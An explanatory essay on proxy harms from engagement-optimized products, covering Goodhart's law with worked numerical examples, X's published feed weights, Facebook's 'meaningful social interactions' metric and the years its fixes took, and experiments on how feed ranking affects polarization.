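# Do Harms from Products Optimized for Engagement Correct Themselves?

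## What are proxy harms, and what would count as correcting them?

A proxy harm is harm that arises because a company tuned a product to raise a proxy, a measurable quantity that the company optimizes in place of what it says it wants. A social network may say it wants to bring friends closer, but it can't log friendship directly. It can log engagement, meaning recorded use of the product such as clicks, reactions, comments, shares, visits and time spent. Facebook, for example, has ranked posts by the comments it expected them to draw. Developers of AI assistants collect approval ratings from users. Developers of companion chatbots, which act as a friend, partner or character over many conversations, can count messages and return visits. Companies chose these measures because they carry some information about what users want, but all of them can rise while users end up worse off.

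People disagree about what happens next. Some expect users, journalists, company researchers, regulators and courts to catch such harms and force companies to fix them. Others expect the harms to persist because they bring in revenue. Deciding between these views requires an explanation of how such harms get into a product and a standard for judging when they are gone.

### How teams optimize a product that has no goals

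The pressure on a feed to capture attention comes from a routine that product teams repeat. They choose a metric, try a change, keep it if the metric rises, and then try the next one. They usually try a change by running an A/B test, an experiment that gives two random groups of users different versions of a product and compares the results. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012), a paper by Microsoft researchers, calls the deciding metric the Overall Evaluation Criterion. In one of its examples, MSN Real Estate, a property site that earned a fee whenever a visitor clicked through to a partner, tested six designs of its "Find a home" box. The criterion was average revenue per user, and the winning design raised revenue by almost 10%.

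Teams need such tests because they are bad at predicting which ideas will work. Only a third of the ideas that Microsoft tested improved the metric they were meant to improve. The same researchers cite a count of about 12,000 randomized experiments at Google in 2009, of which roughly 10% led to business changes. Such a company discards most of what its engineers propose and keeps what improves the metric. After a few thousand rounds, the product fits the metric closely, possibly without anyone having intended or even noticed the features that improve it.

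Recommender systems, the software that chooses and orders what each user sees, add a faster loop. X (2026), the social network that used to be Twitter, describes the loop in the published code of its For You feed. A model takes in what a user has liked, replied to and shared. For each candidate post it then estimates the probability that this user will like it, reply to it, repost it, linger on it, block its author and so on. The score is a weighted sum:

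score = Σ (weight × probability of the action)

X's ranking model gives blocks, mutes and reports negative weights. X says it has removed every hand-engineered feature and most rules of thumb, so no engineer decides to rank furious posts above kind ones. The model learns from users' behavior and orders the feed, which then shapes the behavior that the company uses to train the next version.

The company's choice of proxy is visible in the weights, which X made public in August 2026. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post whose author read the code with the help of an AI tool, puts the weight on a like at 0.5, on a reply at 5, and on copying a link at 40 times a like. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, gives the same forty-to-one ratio. The weights determine the order of posts by multiplying the predicted probability of each action. Rare actions need large weights to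 have any noticeable effect, so these figures don't mean that one reply beats ten likes. Suppose a user has a 10% chance of liking a pleasant post and a 1% chance of replying to it, which contributes 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.10. An irritating post with a 4% chance of a like and a 3% chance of a reply gets 0.02 + 0.15 = 0.17 and ranks higher.

### Goodhart's law, with one example worked through

Goodhart's law now usually means that a measure tends to stop tracking what it is meant to measure once somebody optimizes it. Charles Goodhart, an adviser to the Bank of England, wrote in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once somebody tries to use it for control. The familiar wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", came later. McIntyre (2000) credits the general version to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who was following Keith Hoskin.

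Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways that optimizing a proxy can fail, all with plausible counterparts in a feed. Regressional failure happens because choosing whatever scores highest on a proxy also selects for a large gap between the proxy and the goal. Extremal failure happens when optimization pushes a product outside the range where anyone has checked how the proxy relates to the goal. Ten extra minutes a day may reflect a better feed, but five extra hours may not. Causal failure comes from acting on the measure directly, as when an app sends more notifications and counts the visits that follow. Adversarial failure happens when other people game the measure, as publishers do when they write posts to bait comments. Manheim and Garrabrant consider regressional failure unavoidable because no measure is exact. It is also the easiest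 of the four to quantify.

Suppose a team can make many changes to a product, and each change moves the proxy by V + H. V is real value to users. H is the effect of features that draw users in without benefiting them, such as autoplaying clips, red notification badges, and arguments that are hard to leave. Let V and H be independent, each with a standard normal distribution (mean zero, standard deviation one). The team ships the 1% of changes that raise the proxy most.

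The proxy, V + H, has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The top 1% of a normal distribution averages 2.67 standard deviations above the mean, so the shipped changes raise the proxy by about 3.77 on average. V and H enter the sum in the same way, so each accounts for half of that increase, about 1.88. If users lose as much from H as they gain from V, welfare is V − H and its expected gain is zero.

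Every shipped change looks like a win to the team, but users on average end up where they started. This is hard to notice because V is positive in more than 99% of the shipped changes, so users can nearly always name something they like about a change. But V − H is statistically independent of V + H, so half of the shipped changes leave users worse off, and the test on the proxy can't be used to tell which half.

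The zero depends on value and pull varying equally. Keeping V and the 1% rule as they are and altering only the spread of H gives quite different results:

| Standard deviation of H | Average proxy gain | Part from V | Part from H | Welfare gain (V − H) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.98 | 2.38 | 0.60 | +1.79 |
| 1 | 3.77 | 1.88 | 1.88 | 0 |
| 2 | 5.96 | 1.19 | 4.77 | −3.58 |

The proxy rises most in the bottom row, where users lose. This result also assumes that a unit of pull harms users as much as a unit of value helps them. If pull neither helps nor harms users, welfare is just V, and users gain in every row, though less than the 2.67 they would have gained if the team could have selected on V itself.

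Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, prove a more general result for normal distributions. Let the goal have variance a, the gap between proxy and goal variance b, and let c be the covariance of the two. Selecting for proxy values above some very high m then brings the goal to about

(a + c) / (a + b + 2c) × m

They state this for a goal that varies more than the gap. At the boundary, where a = b = 1 and c = 0, the fraction is one half, which is V's share in the example. They call the case "benign" because the goal keeps rising, even though the correlation between proxy and goal falls toward zero among the selected options.

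A heavy-tailed gap between the proxy and the goal, in which a few changes produce far larger gaps than the rest, is more worrying. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the tail of the gap determines whether over-optimizing a measure is useless or harmful. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct an example in which large gaps tend to accompany small values of the goal, and pushing the proxy up drives the goal to its minimum. They also call for measurements of such tails in real applications. Without those measurements, we can use the mathematics to explain how optimization harms people, but not to estimate how often it does.

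A bug in an experiment at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, once produced H with hardly any V. It gave users very poor search results, yet two of the company's main measures rose, distinct queries per user by over 10% and revenue per user by over 30%, because people had to search again and the ads looked better next to bad results. Kohavi and colleagues remark that if these measures had reflected the company's long-term goals, Bing would have degraded its results on purpose. They argued that the key metric to raise was sessions per user, roughly how often people come back. Many other revenue gains don't come from making the product worse. In the later book *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, Kohavi describes a new layout for ad titles that raised Bing's revenue by 12%, worth over $100 million a year in the United States, without significantly hurting the key measures of user experience.

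### What would count as a correction

From here on, a change counts as a correction only if someone has shown that it reduced the harm. Announcements, fines, and optional settings that users have to find and turn on do not count. Getting from harm to repair takes five steps, called the correction chain, and the repair can fail at any of them.

1. Detection: somebody has to notice that users are worse off. This fails when the harm registers as success, as it did on Bing's revenue figures. Anyone can see that search results are poor, but a gradual loss of sleep across millions of people is much harder to see.
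2. Attribution to the design: somebody has to trace the harm to a feature or a metric. Kohavi and colleagues needed weeks to months of work for each of the puzzling results they explained, and they had full access to the data. Outsiders have far less. According to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026), the code that X published in January 2026 did not give researchers what they needed to understand the feed. The August release went further, with the weights included and a review by outside specialists beforehand, but Business Standard's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* notes that X still withholds the systems that predict whether a post breaks its rules.
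3. A decision to act: the people in charge may understand the harm and leave it alone, because the repair would lower the number that pays for the product.
4. A change to the product: the company may add an optional tool and keep the ranking as it was, or swap one proxy for another with the same flaw.
5. A check that it worked: somebody has to measure whether users are better off, and an A/B test can miss the answer. Experimenters fix the size of each group themselves, so a test cannot reveal whether a better product would attract more users or a worse one drive them away. Kohavi and colleagues say openly that they assume a better experience brings in more users.

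Four questions help in judging any correction that a company or government claims to have made. How long after the first evidence of harm did it come? Did the metric the product is optimized for change, or did the company only add an optional tool? Did the change cover every user, only minors, or only one country? Did anyone measure the result?

Sessions per user does well on the question about the metric because it became a key component of the criterion Bing used to judge experiments, and so affected far more experiments than the one with the bug. The evidence that users gained is weaker, for the reason just given. X's "Under the Hood" page, which the company introduced with its August code, shows the opposite pattern. It lets people see labels that may limit the reach of their posts, but it doesn't change the ranking. X is piloting the page with a random selection of accounts that are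 at least a year old and posted at least ten times in the previous month. Using it is optional, and someone who only reads the feed gets nothing from it.

### Two expectations

Optimists expect feedback and law to correct proxy harms, and they rely first on the company's own interest. Kohavi and colleagues compare the revenue from Bing's bug to that of a shop raising its prices, where revenue rises for a while and then customers move to competitors. If H works like that, a company that looks more than a few months ahead has reason to find and fix it. The company is also unusually well equipped to do so, since it can test a repair on a random sample of users and undo a mistake by changing code. Users also correct the product as they use it. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us* welcomed the heavy weight that Twitter's earlier formula put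 on predicted negative feedback, because it let people teach the feed what they did not want. When self-interest isn't enough, employees and journalists can publish what they find, and regulators and courts can make the harm expensive for the company. People who hold this view don't have to claim that correction is quick, but they do have to show that harms shrink once people know about them.

Pessimists expect entrenchment, in which a known harm persists because the company, its rivals or its users depend on what causes it. Advertisers pay for attention whether it came from V or from H, so removing H costs revenue at once, and the first company to do so may lose attention to a rival. Users may stay even if they are unhappy. In a collective trap, people keep using a product because others do, though they would prefer that nobody had it. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for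 AI* (2020) argues that current business practices make Goodhart failures worse, and some writers on AI risk extend the point to AI development as a whole. Proxies can also get worse over time. The Knight First Amendment Institute praised Twitter's earlier formula for apparently leaving out how long people pause on a post, since ranking by pauses amplifies trashy content that people can't help staring at. X's 2026 model does predict pauses, and *A Like Is Worth 0.5* finds a small positive weight, 0.004, on each second of them. On this view, the Bing case offers little reassurance, because someone who gets bad search results knows it and can try another search engine within seconds, whereas someone absorbed in a feed may see nothing to complain about and may not be able to find the same friends elsewhere.

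## What happened when Facebook ranked posts by meaningful social interactions?

In January 2018 Facebook began to favor posts in the News Feed, the stream of posts users see when they open the site, that it expected to produce "meaningful social interactions" (MSI). It measured MSI by assigning points to comments, reactions and shares. Facebook presented the change as good for users' wellbeing, but within a year some of its researchers were warning that the change rewarded outrage. Their warnings appear in internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former product manager, disclosed in 2021.

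### A replacement for time spent

Facebook's users commented, liked and reshared less and less through 2017, and they had been writing fewer original posts for years. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a Wall Street Journal article by Hagey and Horwitz based on internal documents, reports that the company feared people might eventually stop using Facebook altogether. A data scientist later wrote that the teams "never really figured out why metrics declined", although they came to suspect the growing amount of video and other professional content.

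Facebook talked publicly about wellbeing. Its post *Hard Questions* (2017), published that December, reviewed research on social media and stressed how much health and happiness depend on relationships. On January 11, 2018, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg announced that the feed would put friends and family first and show less from publishers and brands, according to Fortune's *Mark Zuckerberg Promises to Make Your Facebook Feed ‘More Meaningful’* (2018). He said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result. Axios reported that the company would stop measuring success by time spent and look at engagement such as comments instead.

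These two motives are compatible. In an internal training video, an employee spoke of an "ethical duty" not to turn users into zombies with too much video, and added that people would probably leave an app that was bad for them. Optimists make the same argument about long-term self-interest, and here the company acted on it. MSI was an attempted correction. Facebook believed that optimizing for time spent had led it to show too much passive video, so it looked for a better proxy.

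### How the points worked

The team had little more than a month to build the metric. *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, Metz's CNN article on the same documents, describes how they chose the weights. The team surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about what feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. They also analyzed experiments in which some posts got a few more likes and others a few more comments, and used the results to predict how many more posts people would write. So the weights reflected both what users said they valued and what the team predicted would get them to post more.

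These were the weights for the first half of 2018:

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, or a reshare with no added text | 5 |
| RSVP to an event | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

Hagey and Horwitz report that an RSVP earned 30 points, but the two accounts otherwise agree. A comment counted as significant if it had at least five different "tokens", roughly words. Facebook then multiplied the points by a number that depended on the relationship between the two people, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers.

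In an invented example, a holiday photo gets 400 likes and 10 significant comments, for a total of 400 + 300 = 700 points. A post that starts a quarrel gets 60 likes, 30 angry reactions and 40 significant comments, for a total of 60 + 150 + 1,200 = 1,410 points. The second post earns about twice the points from less than a third as many interactions, because angry comments score the same as kind ones.

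The multipliers could have offset this if strangers did most of the arguing. If strangers supplied all of the second post's points, its total would fall to 423. But the multipliers don't reduce the points from family arguments, and if interactions between friends also count in full, the second post stays ahead until strangers supply about 72% of its points.

Another part of the ranking, "downstream MSI", raised a post if Facebook predicted that people would comment on it or share it further down a chain of reshares. Facebook did not publish the formula, but an example with invented numbers shows why this part could matter. Suppose a user has a 10% chance of writing a significant comment on a post, which adds 0.10 × 30 = 3 points. The user also has a 2% chance of resharing the post, and a reshare would draw ten more significant comments down the chain, which adds 0.02 × 10 × 30 = 6 points.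 The expected comments from people the user may never have met therefore add twice as many points as the user's own.

This fits poorly with the company's survey. Respondents cared more about who interacted with them than about how, and many placed little value on having their posts reshared, because they saw a reshare as an interaction between the sharer and the sharer's friends. Friends may well comment on and reshare each other's posts, but a post can get thousands of comments and reshares without bringing anyone closer.

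Metz quotes a November 2019 research note that credits MSI with increases during 2018 in social interactions, daily users, revenue and time spent looking at the News Feed. Hagey and Horwitz cite tests from August 2018 in which time on the platform fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, while the decline in comments slowed. Time in the feed could have risen while total time on Facebook fell if people watched less video elsewhere on the platform, but neither article establishes whether they did.

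### The warnings

At least one employee worried about the weights early on. In a message quoted by Nieman Lab (2021), the employee asked, "to play devil's advocate", whether weighting reactions at five times a like would fill the feed with controversial posts rather than agreeable ones. A report carried by Canal Meio dates the question to late 2017, before the launch. By the summer of 2018, Facebook's data scientists had surveyed users repeatedly, and many of them felt that their feeds had got worse. Users did find posts from close connections more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances, so the change had real benefits, but according to Hagey and Horwitz, the emphasis on comments and reshares outweighed them.

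That fall Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, emailed a senior Facebook official to complain that the most divisive material was going viral. His example was a BuzzFeed list of 21 things that white people supposedly can't help saying. It drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people who attacked BuzzFeed for writing it or argued about race. If all those comments were long enough to count as significant, the post earned at least as many points as 545,000 likes, before any discount for distance. Peretti wrote that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform". BuzzFeed had its own reasons to complain, since its traffic had fallen 13% in the first half of the year, but Facebook's researchers soon found something similar in their own data.

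In a November 2018 memo, "Does Facebook reward outrage?", a researcher reported that BuzzFeed links with more negative comments also got more clicks. The same held for 13 other popular publishers and domains. The researcher expected some publishers to exploit this at their audience's expense and compared the result to feeding users fast food. The finding doesn't show that MSI created this correlation, which may well have existed before 2018.

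In April 2019, two Facebook researchers wrote up evidence that the ranking had changed people's behavior, based on what European political parties had told the company. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the share of its posts that were negative had risen from 50% to 80% because of the new algorithm. Spanish parties said they were trapped in negative campaigning, and the researchers heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India. Changing posts to suit the ranking is adversarial failure in Manheim and Garrabrant's sense. A party that runs negative campaigns has a motive to blame an algorithm, but complaints from several countries are harder to dismiss than a complaint from one.

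Other evidence from Spain is weaker. Hagey and Horwitz cite the digital risk firm Constella Intelligence, which found that insults and threats on public Facebook pages about Spanish politics and society rose 43% in 15 months. Those months followed the fall 2017 clashes over Catalan independence, which could account for much of the increase.

Outsiders could see part of the pattern too. NewsWhip, a company that tracks social media, found that engagement in early 2019 was 50% higher than in 2018 and about 10% higher than in 2017. Articles on abortion, religion and guns did well, and "angry" was the most common reaction to political content. Nieman Lab's *One year in, Facebook's big algorithm change* (2019) reported these findings but cautioned that such material might have risen even without the new ranking. NewsWhip had no comparison group of users with the old feed, so it could not separate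 the ranking's effect from other causes.

### What Facebook changed, and when

In April 2019 a data scientist proposed reducing the spread of "deep reshares", posts that reach someone who is neither a friend nor a follower of the original author. Other staff had found that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshares. Staff then tried reducing the role of the downstream term for posts on civic and health topics. In early tests this reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made the change for both categories in the spring of 2020.

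Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, then presented Zuckerberg with a proposal to extend the change to other kinds of posts. In a memo from April 2020 she told colleagues, "Mark doesn't think we could go broad". He was open to testing, she wrote, but "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." We have his answer only in her words, but if she reported it accurately, he set a condition that a good fix could easily fail to meet. The complaint about MSI was that it counted quarrels as meaningful interactions. A change that reduced quarrels would tend to lower MSI, and that drop would look like a tradeoff even though the change was working as intended.

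Limiting the repair to civic and health posts had another weakness, because Facebook had to identify them with a classifier, a program that sorts content by topic. *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, an undated internal Facebook announcement, reported that the civic classifier missed a lot of civic content in many countries at risk of violence. Staff planned a month-long test in most of the highest-risk countries, excluding the United States. Three groups, totaling 3% of users, would each get one change: a speed limit on fast-moving reshares, a lower rank for posts two or more reshares deep, or the removal of the downstream term from all content. Another 1% would be the control group. Staff had already lowered the rank of deep reshares in Sri Lanka and Ethiopia and found that this reduced inflammatory content.

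The journalist Jeff Horwitz later told the Harvard Gazette (2021) that limiting how far reshares spread was very effective and required neither staff nor hard choices about censorship. He said he was still trying to understand why Facebook had not adopted fixes that would not have hurt its business much.

Fixing the weights of the reaction emojis took longer, although it was technically simple. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) uses the documents to trace what happened. Facebook cut all reactions from five points to four in 2018. In 2019, its data scientists confirmed that posts drawing angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity or low-quality news. That July, a proposal began to circulate to count several emojis as no more than a like, or as nothing. Facebook rejected a worldwide version at the last minute because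 it was reluctant to treat different emotions differently. Staff raised the idea again later that year, and one suggested removing the angry button, but the weights didn't change.

People did not agree on what an angry reaction meant. Zuckerberg once encouraged users to click it to show that they disliked something, but a click made Facebook show them more posts like that.

In 2020, after further research found that people disliked getting angry reactions on their own posts, Facebook cut the weight of all reactions to 1.5 points. It then asked its communications staff whether a weight of 0 or 0.5 for "angry" would be more "externally defendable", Metz reports, and set it to zero that fall. Facebook also raised "love" and "sad" to two points and stopped counting single-character comments, which had been worth 15 points each and which people had used to game the system.

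This time Facebook measured the result. Users saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, and they were as active as before. That meets the standard for a correction, and it suggests that Facebook had tolerated the harm for years to avoid a drop in activity that would not have happened.

It is debatable how much the angry weight mattered. The Cato Institute points out that people used "love" 25 to 30 times as often as "angry", so "love" had far more influence on what Facebook promoted. Merrill and Oremus's figures support this. They report 429 million angry reactions and 11 billion loves a week, which at five points each would be about 2.1 billion and 55 billion points. But ranking compares individual posts, and angry reactions were concentrated on the worst ones, so a small total could still push those posts up the feed. The points that posts still earned for comments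 limited the repair more. With the angry weight at zero, the quarrelsome post in the earlier example still gets 1,260 points, compared with 700 for the holiday photo.

Facebook usually limited bad posts by demoting them, but demotion could not make up for weights like these. It often meant cutting a post's score in half, which was enough for an average post with a score of a few hundred. In 2019 a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit and that a few reached as high as a billion, so a post could lose half its score and still appear at the top of the feed.

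Facebook began to reduce the weight of comments in August 2021, but only for political posts, which it estimated made up about 3% of what people saw. Stepanov and Gupta (2021), in *Political Content in Feeds*, announced tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares and more to predicted negative feedback. Facebook applied the lower weights on comments and shares worldwide in July 2022. In surveys, people who had the new ranking reported seeing less content that they did not find valuable. Such surveys come closer to measuring benefit than click counts do, but Facebook ran these itself and published no figures.

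Meta, as Facebook's parent company is now called, also tried demoting sensitive topics such as politics more heavily in the United States and Canada. Engagement with traditional news outlets fell by 40% to 60% while less trustworthy outlets gained, according to Washington Examiner's *Facebook muted political content despite 'high and inefficient' costs*, and Zuckerberg ended the program by the end of June 2022. Complaints about misinformation had also grown, The Washington Times (2023) reported. Stronger demotion was therefore not necessarily better, and some of the caution inside the company had a basis.

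The milder fix may not have lasted. In September 2024, users had to change a default setting to see more political content. By May 2025, Meta was describing the same setting as a way to see less. In *To Evaluate Meta’s Shift, Focus on the Product Changes, Not the Moderation*, Iyer (2025), who had worked at Meta for over four years, asked whether the company would also restore the rewards for comments and shares on sensitive topics. He considered such product changes more important than Meta's retreat from fact-checking.

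### Facebook's defense

Facebook defended the 2018 change in a 2021 memo to staff, *Our Position on Polarization and Elections*, saying that research on wellbeing had driven it and that the company had kept refining the metric. Facebook also argued that political polarization in the United States began rising decades before social media existed, and that it has fallen in a number of other countries where many people use social media. The company added that polarizing content also circulates on messaging apps like WhatsApp, which have no ranking algorithm. A spokeswoman told CNN that MSI was not a "sea change", because the feed had already taken likes, comments and shares into account.

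These are good arguments against the claim that MSI divided America. But Facebook's staff had made a narrower claim, that the weights gave angry and misleading posts more reach and gave publishers and parties a reason to produce them. That can be true even where polarization has other causes or is falling. The spokeswoman's point is harder for the critics to answer, because if the old feed already rewarded comments and shares, some of what people blamed on the 2018 change was probably there before.

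Facebook knew that putting friends and family ahead of viral videos would reduce the time people spent on the site. In *Mark Zuckerberg's full response re FB whistleblower testimony*, Zuckerberg asked whether a company that put profit first would make such a change. He added, in a passage also printed in GoLocalProv's *Zuckerberg on Devastating Facebook Outage, Whistleblower Report, and More*, that advertisers don't want their ads next to harmful content. The willingness to give up time counts in Facebook's favor. But the company was also trying to stop a fall in engagement that it saw as a threat to the business, and the internal note on 2018 lists revenue among the things that rose. His argument shows that Facebook would trade one metric for another, but it doesn't settle whether the company would accept a lasting loss.

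### How long the repairs took

Detection worked relatively well. Employees raised the problem with the weights around the launch, users reported worse feeds within months, and the memo on outrage came ten months after the announcement. Attributing the problems to the design was harder, because it was unclear from publishers' and political parties' complaints how much was due to the algorithm and how much to the politics of the time. The best evidence came when Facebook changed the downstream term or the weight on angry reactions and misinformation fell, which gave the company good reason to think that the weights were part of the cause.

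Most of the delay came at the third step, the decision to act. The dates below run from the first clear evidence or proposal inside the company to the change that followed.

| Problem | Evidence or proposal | Change | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSI reduces daily Android users in India | April 2018 | More video alongside MSI in 11 countries, by September 2018 | 5 months |
| Reshares spread harmful posts | April 2019 | Downstream term reduced for civic and health posts, spring 2020 | About a year |
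| Angry reactions promote bad posts | July 2019 | Weight cut to zero, September 2020 | 14 months |
| Negative comments bring publishers more clicks | November 2018 | Less weight on comments and shares for political posts worldwide, July 2022 | 3 years 8 months |

Facebook responded fastest to the problem in the first row, which was a loss of users rather than a harm to them. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because every manager watches the number of daily users, whereas staff had to argue about what counted as toxic and whether anger could be legitimate. Some pointed out that angry posts might be essential to protests against corrupt regimes. Still, the proposal to cut the weight given to angry reactions needed no new technology, and its author called it an easy fix.

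Facebook did change its ranking, but most of the changes covered only certain topics or countries. The change to the weight of angry reactions was the exception. For the final check, Facebook's data scientists measured misinformation, disturbing content and activity. Those measurements provide little evidence about whether users had closer friendships or felt better, the benefits Facebook publicly gave as its reason for adopting MSI.

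## How good is the evidence that engagement ranking does harm?

Facebook's own measurements left open whether users felt better, but outside researchers have studied that question and related ones. Critics of engagement ranking often treat three claims as one: that ranking changes what people see, that using social media lowers wellbeing, and that ranking is what lowers it. Researchers have good evidence for the first claim. On the second, they have decent evidence that Facebook slightly lowers adults' wellbeing, but they disagree about teenagers. They have hardly any evidence for the third.

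Most of these studies report effects in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much people differ from one another. An effect of 0.1 SD would move a person from the 50th percentile to the 54th.

### What ranking puts in front of people

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared two feeds for each of 806 Twitter users in February 2023. One held the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown them, and the other held the ten newest tweets from accounts they followed. The users rated all the tweets in a shuffled order. Ranked tweets expressed 0.47 standard deviations (SD) more anger and 0.24 SD more hostility toward the other political side, and they left readers feeling 0.17 SD worse about that side.

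The researchers also asked users whether they wanted to see tweets like these. Users slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall (0.06 SD), but they liked the ranked political tweets less than the newest political ones (0.18 SD). Twitter's own A/B tests had shown that people spent more time on the ranked feed, so for political tweets, the feed people spent more time on was not the one they said they preferred. Ranking by stated wishes has problems too. Reordering the same tweets by what users said they wanted reduced hostility, but almost entirely because attacks on the reader's own side disappeared. Attacks on the other side remained about as common.

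This was a snapshot of a group younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users in general, and rating twenty tweets is not much like scrolling. A longer experiment on Bluesky, a smaller network that lets outsiders write their own feed algorithms, had similar results. William Brady and colleagues randomly assigned 2,000 users to different feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 US election, according to Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026). Compared with a newest-first feed, an engagement-based feed increased moral outrage and political content by about 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it. Users of the engagement feed came to see their network as more hostile to the other party, but their own posting, liking and sharing did not change significantly. The researchers wrote the engagement algorithm themselves,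 so they tested an imitation of the algorithms X and Meta use.

### The 2020 election experiments

Ranking might polarize people by showing them angrier politics. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, tested this with Meta's cooperation on about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users, giving some of them newest-first feeds for three months in late 2020. Those users spent much less time on the platforms and, on Facebook, saw less uncivil content, but they saw more political and more untrustworthy content on both. The researchers had predicted less polarization over issues, according to Tech Policy Press' *A primer on the Meta 2020 US election research studies*, but they detected no change in polarization. In a companion experiment, they removed reshared posts from some users' Facebook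 feeds. Those users saw less political news, including less from untrustworthy sources, but the researchers again detected no change in opinions.

Critics later pointed out that Facebook's ranking was not operating normally during the experiment. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) note that Meta made 63 emergency changes to the feed around the election, which the 2023 paper did not report. Using other data from Meta, they found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% during a period that overlapped with the experiment.

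A rough calculation shows how much the emergency changes could have affected the result. The ranked feed contained 40.9% less untrustworthy content than the newest-first feed, or 59.1 units for every 100. If the changes had cut that figure by 24% throughout the experiment, normal ranking would have given 59.1 / 0.76, or about 78 units, which is 22% less than the newest-first feed instead of 41% less. The true correction could be smaller, because the drop in untrustworthy views began on November 3, nearly six weeks into the experiment. It could also be larger, because a surge of false claims about the election may have hidden part of the changes' effect. The two groups of researchers also defined untrustworthy content differently.

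Courthouse News reported that *Science* published the criticism with a reply from the original authors. They had already cautioned in their paper that a different ranking system might have given different results. Michael Wagner, the study's independent observer, said that Facebook had disclosed the emergency changes publicly but that the researchers had not discussed them much. Meta said it had been forthcoming. Critics argued in *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer* that the episode raises fundamental questions about the reliability of data from such collaborations.

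The random assignment is still valid, so the researchers measured the difference between a newest-first feed and the ranked feed Facebook ran that fall. But if Facebook had made its ranked feed unusually mild, the two groups' feeds differed less than they normally would, and finding no effect on polarization is weaker evidence about ordinary ranking.

### Why switching ranking off may show too little

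An experiment on X suggests another reason for caution about those results. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid 4,965 American users to use either the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in summer 2023. Switching from the chronological feed to the ranked one raised engagement by 0.14 SD and moved opinions on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 SD. Switching from the ranked feed to the chronological one changed none of the political attitudes that the researchers measured.

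The likely reason is that ranking changes whom people follow. People new to the ranked feed began to follow conservative activists, whose posts would still have appeared in a chronological feed. Turning ranking off therefore leaves much of its effect in place. However, the people who started on the chronological feed made up only 24% of the sample and had chosen it themselves, so they might react differently from other users.

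People will disagree about whether a conservative shift is a harm. The shift may not come from optimizing for engagement, since Gauthier and colleagues say the effects depend on the preferences of X's owner. Neither switch had a detectable effect on affective polarization (dislike of the other party's supporters).

Changing which posts the feed favors has worked better than turning ranking off. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes and Partisan Animosity* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that used a browser extension to reorder the X feeds of 1,256 people. After three days of normal use, the extension spent a week moving posts that expressed partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes up for some people and down for others. People who saw fewer of these posts felt 2.1 points warmer toward the other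 party on a 100-point scale, and people who saw more felt 2.5 points colder. The paper equates each change with about three years of the long-term trend in the United States. The 95% confidence interval for the warmer group runs from 0.15 to 4.06, so the effect could be close to zero. The hostile posts drew no more engagement than other political posts, although political posts drew more than nonpolitical ones. So the experiment is evidence that hostile posts do harm, but only indirect evidence that engagement ranking spreads them.

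*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest independent test. It gave 9,386 people either the normal feeds or one of five alternatives on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months. The alternatives included feeds that favored civil or bridge-building posts and feeds that added reliable news. Taken together, the alternatives reduced polarization by 0.027 standard deviations. Engagement barely changed, with time spent falling by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and rising by 0.32 on X. However, users reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. The test also relied on a browser extension, which could not change what people saw on their phones.

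Effects this small are hard for outsiders to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d standard deviations at the usual 5% significance level, a simple two-group experiment needs roughly

n = 15.7 / d²

people in each group. That is about 1,600 for an effect of 0.1 SD, but about 17,000 for one of 0.03. Researchers can manage with fewer if they survey the same people before and after, as Stray and colleagues did. A referee whose comments appear in the review file of Brady's *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* raised this problem before the Bluesky experiment began. The referee noted that one of the larger known effects of a changed feed on polarization was only 0.03 to 0.06 SD, in a study of 17,635 people. A company can run the same test on millions of users, though it need not publish the result.

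### Does using social media lower wellbeing?

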